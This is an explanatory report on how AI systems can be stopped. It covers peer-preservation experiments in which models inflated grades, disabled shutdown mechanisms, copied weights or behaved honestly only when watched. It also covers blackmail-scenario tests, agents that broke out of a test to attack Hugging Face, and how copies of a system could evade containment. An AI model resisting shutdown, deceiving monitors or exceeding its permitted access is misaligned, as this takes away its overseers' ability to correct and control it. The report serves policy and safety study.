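A system might also interfere with the shutdown of a different system. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026 for this behavior. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. At a fictional company, a model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that held the other model's weights. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers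 never asked the first model to protect its peer, though it could read about how the two had worked together.

Every model tested sometimes protected another model from shutdown. Some inflated the other model's grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server, and some behaved honestly only when they believed people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had worked together well. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly instead, refusing the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Having a peer also affected how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one.

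The researchers don't know why this happens. The models might be playing a role, imitating stories in their training data, or applying what they have learned about avoiding harm too broadly. An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, makes loyalty among AI systems seem a less likely explanation. When a low grade would get a human employee fired, the models protected the human about as much as they had protected an AI.

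The replication covered five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed that models usually protect a good colleague more than a bad one, but it did not consistently reproduce the original rates. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again. The 99.7% is therefore better evidence that the behaviour exists than of how common it is. Among five sizes of one Qwen model, the larger ones generally showed the behaviour less. More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2.

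This behaviour could undermine detection as well as shutdown, because companies use AI models to monitor other AI models. A monitor that expected an alert to lead to the other model's shutdown might report on that model too favourably. Kahn raises the same concern about businesses in which one agent supervises others. A company could reduce the risk by not telling the monitor what happens after an alert, and by checking its reports against sessions that people have already graded.

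### From staged tests to real use

Staged tests are best for showing that a model can behave in a certain way under some conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often it does so, because researchers choose the conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak, based on two studies. In one, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put 16 models into invented crises, including one in which a model could blackmail the supervisor who planned to shut it down. The scenario made harmful action the only way to preserve the model's goal. A model might have treated this as a puzzle, and some models argued that they were serving the company's interests.

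Results from more ordinary settings are encouraging. In March 2026 Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues reported scheming rates close to zero when agents had realistic opportunities to scheme to preserve themselves, gain resources or protect their goals. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, at 3% in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence and strong goals could raise the rate a lot, but text from the prompts of real commercial agents rarely did. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests in Google's research code, where Gemini models didn't scheme unless the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal.

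The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't resist shutdown either, as far as anyone has reported, although they ignored many other limits. Perhaps they had no inclination to resist, or perhaps OpenAI stopped them without asking, so they had little opportunity. Strong goals can also come from training rather than a prompt. If a company trains a model to be persistent, as OpenAI did, the model might keep trying even when somebody tells it to stop.

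Low rates of resistance in ordinary use are valuable, since most shutdowns will be ordinary. They are less reassuring about a system with a harmful goal of its own, because Biyani and colleagues tested only whether models would resist in order to finish tasks that people had given them. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending a shutdown request would have scored as fully compliant, as would a system waiting to make Bostrom's treacherous turn.

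## How a running AI system is stopped

A company that can't count on an AI system to obey a shutdown request can still take away what the system needs to run, such as its passwords, network connection, chips or electricity. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) compares this to the tech-support advice to turn a computer off and on again. The advice works for a laptop because there is only one machine to turn off and its owner knows where it is.

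### Why there is no single plug

Running a model means loading its weights into the memory of a group of chips. A company with millions of users loads the same weights onto many groups, and software divides the users' requests among them. If one group fails, the software sends its requests to the others. Engineers designed the system this way so that a broken machine wouldn't interrupt the service, but as a result, switching off a few machines barely affects the model.

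The developer of an AI system often doesn't own the machines it runs on. Customers can use Anthropic's Claude models through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so stopping every copy of Claude would involve at least four companies.

Each model also has many versions. Developers save checkpoints during training, retrain the finished model for particular jobs, and use its outputs to train smaller models. If one version has a dangerous tendency, the others may have it too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its research model and the models derived from it, but overlooked one checkpoint until 29 July.

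### The levels of stopping

A developer will usually try the narrowest stop that might be enough and widen it if the trouble continues. The times below are rough estimates for an operator who has prepared.

| Level | Who controls it | Likely time | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | The user, or a monitor that can pause it | Seconds | Programs the agent has started |
| One agent | The business using it, or the developer | Seconds to minutes | Other agents it has started or instructed |
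| A class of workload, such as one kind of test | The developer | Minutes to hours | The same model doing other work |
| A model and its derivatives | The developer and every cloud company that hosts it | Hours to days | Copies outside those companies |
| Credentials and network access | Security staff, and the owners of any outside services | Minutes to days | The model itself, with less ability to act |
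| A cluster (machines that staff manage as one system) | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes to hours | Copies in other clusters |
| A data centre | The operator of the building | Minutes to hours | Copies in other data centres |

Businesses can already buy tools for the narrowest levels. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry, which monitors agents independently and can quarantine one within milliseconds if it crosses a security boundary. Somebody still has to decide where that boundary is. A boundary around permitted services would not have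 stopped OpenAI's agents from building their first message board, because they were allowed to use the service they built it on.

Ending the sessions in progress isn't enough to stop a whole class of workload, because a researcher or an automatic scheduler can start new ones. In July OpenAI also had to block its hacking test from running at all. It is now building tools to halt tests by workload, type of agent or type of task. Under its new procedure, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company is also working on shutdowns that need no human decision.

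Cutting off credentials and network access leaves the model running but limits what it can do. OpenAI initially denied its research workloads all outbound network access. A company can cut off access to its own systems quickly, but only the owner of an outside service can cancel that service's passwords, so Hugging Face had to replace its own. Staff also have to replace the keys that create credentials, since an agent with one of these keys can issue itself a new password as soon as they cancel the old one.

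If an agent has had administrator control of a cluster, staff may no longer be able to trust the software they would use to stop it. OpenAI therefore wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Cutting the power to a data centre avoids relying on that software, but the operator also has to turn off the batteries and generators that keep the machines running through a power cut. Every other customer in the building loses service too, and the weights are still on the disks when the power returns.

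### What a complete stop needs

A company could use every level in the table and still not know whether the shutdown was complete, because that requires knowing where every copy is. Suppose a developer has 500 running and stored copies of a model family, and each has an independent 99% chance of being in the developer's records. On average, five copies will be missing from the records, and the chance that the records are complete is under 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

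If every stored copy is encrypted, the company can disable even copies missing from its records by withdrawing the key. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their keys. Withdrawing a key doesn't affect a copy already loaded into a chip's memory or an unencrypted copy that somebody has taken elsewhere.

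The stop command also has to travel by a route that the AI system can't alter. One solution is to let each machine run only while it keeps receiving signed permission. An agent that blocked the signal would then shut itself down. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should similarly need regular authorisation from equipment that people control. For large power systems, he wants a physical shutdown that a cyberattack alone can't bypass, and a restart that requires two people to identify themselves in person. The company should also check independently that the machines have stopped, for example by measuring their electricity use, because staff reports can be wrong, as OpenAI's was on 23 July.

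When an agent is stopped, its unfinished work has to be left in a safe state. For example, the agent may be halfway through moving money between accounts. A well-designed database treats the transfer as a single transaction, which either finishes or has no effect. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes rollback tools that can return files and databases to an earlier state. But nobody can roll back an e-mail that a customer has already read. When an action can't be undone, the company has to decide beforehand whether a person should finish the halted task, try to repair its effects, or leave it alone.

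A hasty stop can destroy evidence, because the contents of a machine's working memory disappear when the power goes off. Responders can avoid this by disconnecting the machine from the network and copying its memory before they halt it, as long as the disconnection holds. OpenAI's agents had stored files on an outside service, and OpenAI preserved the files before removing public access to them. If staff had deleted the files, they might have taken longer to connect the agents to the Hugging Face attack.

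A company needs a rule for restarting a system it has stopped. When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within a day. OpenAI now decides on each workload separately and imposes conditions on its environment, network access, monitoring and review. A stricter rule would keep the system off until the developer could explain the misbehaviour and show that the cause was gone. That might take weeks, and for some models the developer might never find a convincing explanation.

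### Published weights

A developer gives up most of this control if it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the weights, retrain the model and run it on their own machines. If 10,000 people download a model and 99% of them delete it when the developer asks, 100 copies remain, and their owners can make more.

Websites can still remove the model's file, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. This would make the model less convenient to use, and many people wouldn't bother to look for another copy. The police could also seize the computer running a particular agent, but nobody could stop every copy of the model.

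Early signs of danger are also harder to see with open models. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that people can use and modify these models without anyone monitoring them. Releasing the model's capabilities this way is therefore almost irreversible, even if the model has done nothing harmful so far. A developer that wants to rely on detecting and stopping problems has to find them before it publishes the weights.

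### Stolen and self-copied weights

A thief could steal the weights of an unpublished model, or the model could copy itself to machines outside the company. Either way, the copy needs computers to run on. If the weights take up two terabytes and each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, one copy would need ten chips just to hold the weights. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $263,000 a year.

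People could therefore catch the copy through its hosting or its payments. Cloud companies normally ask customers for identification and a way to pay. A system could use stolen accounts or break into other people's machines, but account holders dispute charges, and owners may notice that their machines have slowed down. The US government also wants closer checks on who rents AI hardware. Haslam (2026) reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* on a rule meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using the hardware remotely. A cloud company that has to know its customers is also more likely to notice a runaway AI system, although the rule isn't aimed at such systems.

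Defenders can stop a system that copies itself without finding every copy at once, as long as they find copies faster than the system replaces them. If each copy survives for *D* days on average and makes a new one every *R* days, it makes an average of *D*/*R* copies in its lifetime. At *D* = 10 and *R* = 5, each copy makes two more, and the total keeps growing. If defenders cut *D* to four days, each copy makes only 0.8 more on average, and the number of copies falls from 1,000 to about 107 after ten generations.

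This calculation assumes that the copies are active. An inactive copy stored on a disk uses no chips, costs almost nothing and gives defenders little to detect. It could restart after they stopped looking. The hardware limit also weakens as engineers learn to compress models into less memory.

Many AI chips are already beyond the authorities' view. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each copy of an AI system needs 20 chips, that would be enough to run 22,500 copies, although the chips' owners presumably want them for other uses.

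These limits would hardly affect a government that stole the weights and ran them in its own data centre, because it would have the chips and wouldn't need to hide from its own police. The developer could stop that copy only by persuading the government to turn it off.

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that governments share more information about computing resources, which would make it easier to find the machines a runaway system was using.

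### Chips that run only with a licence

If every advanced chip needed permission to run, people could stop a stolen model without knowing where it was. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how this could work. Each data-centre chip would contain a protected security module that checked for approved software and a current operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and the module would block the chip from operating without a valid one.

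A chip's licence can expire after a set time or a set number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the second kind, in which the chip shuts down or slows once it has used its licensed operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "pause button" for governments. A time limit would be better for an emergency stop, because a chip with enough licensed operations for a month at full speed could run for ten months at a tenth of that speed.

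Refusing to renew chips' licences stops the chips quickly only if the licences are short. If chips have 30-day licences that expire on different dates, a chip will run for another 15 days on average after the regulator stops renewing them. With one-hour licences, the average is half an hour, but each chip needs 8,760 renewals a year, and a two-hour fault in the licensing service would shut down every chip that depended on it.

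The basic technology exists. CNAS points out that iPhones use similar mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and that Google uses them to check whether anyone has tampered with chips in its data centres. But commercial versions aren't usually built to withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading companies could develop sufficiently secure versions with 18 months to four years of serious work. It suggested starting with software updates for exported chips, then making chips that reveal tampering, and later making chips that resist it.

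*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger design for future chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks instead of one security module. Each block would check the licence separately and stop essential operations if the licence was missing, so an attacker could no longer get around the check by defeating a single block. However, if the blocks all have the same design, a flaw in it could affect them all.

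The most serious technical objection is that nobody has shown that such chips would be secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware security problems as severe and unsolved, partly because chip companies appear not to follow practices such as having leading outside experts attack their designs. A hidden flaw could let a thief run a chip without a licence, or let an attacker or an AI system switch off chips that hospitals and defenders were using.

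Companies also dislike the idea of building kill switches into chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the US bill of that name, quotes the slogan and replies that the bill forbids such things. But the passage it quotes from the bill says only that the bill is not to be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would also have officials assess whether chips need further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch.

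The US is working on ways to locate chips, but not on ways to stop them. The Chip Security Act would require companies to check whether exported chips have been diverted, for example through inspections or location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December, and criticises the Act's deadlines as too long. The chip industry's trade association has publicly called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia staff told him they could track the chips.

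Nvidia announced on 30 November that it will require foreign cloud providers that rent out its data-centre chips to prove where the chips are (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*). It will also send inspectors (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). A reliable register of chips would help defenders find the computers running a stolen model, but somebody would still have to switch them off.

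Even if Congress required licences tomorrow, chips already in use would keep working without them unless their owners accepted an update. CNAS notes that only a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only those countries would need to agree. That would help with future chips, but only until another country could make comparable ones.

### Circuit breakers for accidents, escalation against an adversary

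Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and increasingly severe measures against a hostile system, one that works against its operators. He divides both kinds of response into three classes. Class 0 ranges from closer monitoring to shutting down one data centre. It covers most of the levels in the earlier table, but it does not cover stopping a model that runs in several companies' data centres. Class 1 includes shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. In Class 2, governments shut down power and industrial production over wide areas. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many more than two or three.

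He would move up a class only when the damage from the incident was likely to be about as large as the damage from the response. Which response would work also depends on how capable the hostile system is and how far it has spread:

| | Has not spread far | Deeply established |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of simple self-copying agents on cloud machines and personal devices |
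| Highly capable | A recent escapee that still depends on computers people can identify | A rogue AI that anticipates countermeasures and actively resists control |

Class 1 measures work only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, so they might do little against a swarm running on personal devices. They work best against a system that has only recently escaped.

The accidental cases vary just as much. A circuit breaker suits a fast chain reaction among AI systems. It does not suit what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, in which a society gradually becomes too dependent on AI to manage without it. No sudden change would trip the breaker, and disconnecting the systems would cut off services that people could no longer provide themselves.

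People may also not know which sort of incident they are facing, and the July attack had features of both. OpenAI's agents weren't trying to escape human control for its own sake, and much of the trouble came from how they encouraged one another. On 5 July OpenAI took the shared service offline, roughly as a circuit breaker would, but the agents built another message board once testing resumed. A response designed for accidents failed because the agents could adapt, even though they had no plan to defeat it.

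Stopping a hostile system requires both containment and what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralisation, which means removing the system before people lift the restrictions. If they restore the network while a working copy remains, they face the same threat again. A system that expected this might hide dormant copies on ordinary devices and set them to restart when the emergency seemed to be over. The surest remedies are to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and network equipment, but he doubts that governments would replace the equipment unless the damage was already enormous.

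### Last-resort options for the whole world

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do if a dangerous AI system had already spread around the world. Vermeer identifies three options that the country might carry out quickly and alone, but considers none of them reliable.

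The least destructive option is to fight the rogue system with another AI. One proposed version, called digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. A hunter/killer would have an advantage because its makers could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But neither tool exists, and each would need to be very good at breaking into computers. If people restricted such a tool enough to keep it under control, it might be too weak to win, but without those restrictions it might go rogue too.

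Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and work together. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The large networks at the core of the internet could stop telling other networks how to reach them. Washington would need control of nearly all of these networks at the same moment, and most of their owners are probably outside the United States.
- The operators of the root servers, which support the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could shut them down. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States, so this is the easiest of the three to arrange. But other machines keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
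- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,500 of these exchange points worldwide. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

An internet shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services and the control of power grids. Copies of the rogue AI would keep running on their machines, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet. Vermeer suspects that a capable system would find other ways to communicate more easily than people would.

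The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics over a wide area. At full strength, a pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy some small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and the large data centres that would be the main targets may have similar protection. Nobody can find out how well the method would work without trying it.

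One nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for the start of a war and fire back. The attack would wreck power grids that people needed to survive and to keep fighting the AI. If the AI had protected robots or backups, it might recover before people did.

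Vermeer's three options could be combined, but he thinks even this might not be enough. He concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most, and that planning with other countries beforehand would make better responses possible. He deliberately left local measures out of his study. If people can identify the machines involved, he expects cutting power to a group of data centres, or even to a region, to be a better choice than a nuclear pulse.

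## Who may order a shutdown, and what it costs

Even cutting power to a few data centres would interrupt services that people rely on. Somebody has to decide that the interruption is worth it, usually before anyone knows whether the danger is real. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this decision on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue. Whether people decide to stop (the fourth premise) depends largely on how much would be lost by stopping and who bears the loss. If the company refuses to stop, the outcome also depends on whether a government can force it to.

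### When a stop is worth its cost

The cost of a stop is certain and immediate, but the benefit is uncertain. Suppose a shutdown costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, which would otherwise happen with probability *p*. On average, the shutdown is worth it when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

If a model earns its developer $100 million a day and is worth another $200 million a day to customers beyond what they pay, a 30-day shutdown costs $9 billion. To avoid a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, the shutdown is worth it at any risk above 0.9%, so the company should stop the model even if it is 99% sure that nothing is wrong.

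A short pause can make sense at a much lower risk. One day costs $0.3 billion. Suppose staff spend the day investigating, have an 80% chance of finding a real danger, and never mistake a harmless model for a dangerous one. If they find a danger they begin the 30-day shutdown, and otherwise they restart the model. The expected cost, in billions of dollars, is

0.3 + *p* × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1,000) = 0.3 + 207.2*p*.

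| Risk of catastrophe | Keep running | Pause for a day, then decide | Shut down for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | $0.32 billion | $9 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.51 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $2.4 billion | $9 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $21 billion | $9 billion |

Pausing for a day to investigate is better than carrying on once the risk is above about 0.04%, or one in 2,600. Above about 4%, the company should go straight to the long shutdown, because the investigation might miss the danger. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the long shutdown always removes the danger. Whatever the numbers, though, a pause that costs a tenth as much is worthwhile at a tenth of the risk in this model. The threshold for pausing also rises if the investigation is less reliable, reaching 0.3% if it finds only 10% of real dangers.

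Most worthwhile pauses will look like mistakes afterwards. If the risk that a model is dangerous is 1%, 99 out of 100 pauses would interrupt a harmless model, even though pausing costs about a quarter as much on average as carrying on. A company that judged its staff by how often they turned out to be right would discourage them from pausing.

The formula is less useful for human extinction because no dollar figure for *L* makes much sense. Any very large figure pushes the threshold below the smallest risk anyone can estimate. People can still choose in advance which events should trigger a pause, and make pausing cheap enough to do often.

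### What pushes people towards waiting

A shutdown costs a company a different amount than it costs society. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $500 billion and would lose all of it in the catastrophe. If a 30-day shutdown costs it $3 billion in sales, it should stop at a risk of 0.6% (3/500), slightly below the threshold that is best for society. But if the shutdown also moved $20 billion of future business to rivals, the company's threshold would rise to 4.6% (23/500). Society would lose little of that $20 billion, because the rivals would gain it. Competition could therefore lead the company to accept about five times as much risk as the public should, even if its managers estimated the risk perfectly.

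If every developer had to pause at once, customers couldn't switch to a competitor, and most of this distortion would disappear. That is a good argument for common rules, although a government order against a single company would still lead its customers to switch.

The person making the decision has a similar problem, because nobody can point to the catastrophe that a shutdown prevented to justify its visible cost. An executive who stops a harmless model has to explain the lost sales to the board, while one who lets a slightly dangerous model run will usually face no consequences.

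Stopping a model costs more when customers depend on it. If hospitals and banks relied on it so heavily that a 30-day shutdown cost $90 billion, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.9% to 9%. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) reports that organisations need a plan for a shutdown. A dangerous model is easier to stop if the hospitals using it can return to their old software for a week. Governments can also depend on a model, and one that uses it for defence has a reason to delay ordering a shutdown.

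Some pressures favor waiting, but public opinion might also lead an official to order a shutdown too readily. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw its best models, though not because they had misbehaved. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

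The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way for a user to get around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyberweapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models could find them too.

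According to *License to model* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer, the government let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic cooperated and didn't go to court. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, and no judge ruled on the question.

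The 18-day shutdown harmed people who had done nothing wrong. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt the cyber defenders it was supposed to help, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. Kohli (2026) points out in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that businesses around the world lost a model overnight that they had built their work on. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a kill switch against Europe. He may well be right, but European companies would have lost the model whatever Washington's motive.

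The episode is good evidence that a cooperative developer can withdraw a public model within hours, but much weaker evidence that a dangerous system can be stopped. The order, as Anthropic quoted it, covered only foreign nationals, so it didn't forbid Anthropic's American staff to keep running the models internally.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing two days before the June letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter set no published standard for when the government may act.

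### Two bills in Congress

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would set such a standard. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, deals mainly with shutdown. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which PolicyRisk lists as H.R. 9925, is a broader bill on audits and transparency, and its section 8 covers emergency orders. Its sponsors took it from a larger package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

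| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that offer others an AI system developed with over $100 million of computing, and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already occurred outside testing | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
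| Who issues the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of the US cybersecurity agency | Secretary of Commerce |
| Internal use | Probably, if the company also sells access | Yes |
| Training | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Time limit | None | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days, court petition within 60 days of the order | Request for a hearing within 10 days, decision within another 30, court review of final orders |
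| Largest penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

The Kill Switch Act's covered incidents include sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", which covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could include an agent that cheats on a programming task, although the government's response would have to be proportionate.

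Under the FRONTIER Act, officials wouldn't have to wait for an incident, but the danger would have to be much greater. The Act uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the state reporting laws (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage).

Neither bill would clearly have authorised a shutdown order during the Hugging Face attack. The Kill Switch Act exempts "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but OpenAI would have had to argue that the exemption still applied after the agents broke out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have had to show that agents looking for clues about a scorer were about to cause a disaster. In any case, nobody in government knew about the attack while it was happening.

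The Commerce Department might also have no power over most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says fall below the 10²⁶ computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing. The Kill Switch Act would be easier to correct because it would have officials update its definitions every year.

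The Kill Switch Act does more than the FRONTIER Act to ensure that a shutdown works. It would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down, and officials to verify that companies had obeyed an order. The FRONTIER Act requires neither. Verification matters because a company can be wrong about its own shutdown, as OpenAI was when it overlooked a checkpoint in July. However, the FRONTIER Act automatically extends an order to modified versions of the model and to models that a developer later trains largely on its outputs.

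The fines may be too small. The developer in the earlier example earns $100 million a day, so it could ignore the order, pay the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million, and still make money. The government could also go to court to enforce either law, but the threat of prison would probably do more than the fine to make executives comply.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains how the Commerce Department might learn of a danger. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers with access to their unredacted records, and a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours. A new under secretary would license the verifiers, read incident reports, write most of the rules and advise on emergency orders. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists these duties and criticises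 how little the bill does to set up the office. With too few engineers, the office could fail to recognise when its legal powers should be used.

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026, and both will lapse in January unless it passes them first. The same deadline applies to the AI Emergency Button Act, which Tom Kean Jr introduced on 24 September, according to McEachran.

### Anthropic's draft and California's order

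A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, while Anthropic was circulating it in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said a passage that would have overridden some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

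Requiring a court's approval first adds a hearing to the response time, though after June it's understandable that Anthropic would want a judge involved. Judges can issue emergency orders quickly when the evidence is ready, but here the evidence might be thousands of transcripts that the developer didn't yet understand. A better compromise might be an order that takes effect at once and expires within a few days unless a judge extends it. The company would lose a few days' sales if the government was wrong, but officials wouldn't have to win a technical argument while the system was running.

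In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. But on 18 September 2026 he signed executive order N-9-26, which calls for an expert panel to develop safety measures, including a kill switch (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). The panel's recommendations were due on 16 November. The state would probably still need a new law to gain the power to stop private companies' models. The FRONTIER Act would override new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers, but that list doesn't mention shutdown, so a state shutdown law might survive.

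### Britain, the European Union and China

In Britain, a proposed amendment would have given ministers power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. The government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, 2026). The headline of Hale's article includes the warning that people would still "be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". A British switch could stop copies running in Britain, though not a system running in Texas. A system that is spreading between countries will be harder to contain if some of them have no legal way to act.

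Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, and to fine a provider that refuses. It can first evaluate the model itself and discuss possible fixes with the provider. That procedure seems better suited to a model that looks unsafe over several weeks than to one that is attacking somebody today. The power covers models on the European market, so it may not reach one that a company is still testing in California.

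China plans for AI incidents much as it plans for natural disasters. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national emergency plan from February 2025 that lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort generative AI incidents into ten types and four severity levels. Like China's general emergency law, the guidelines divide the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They also recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

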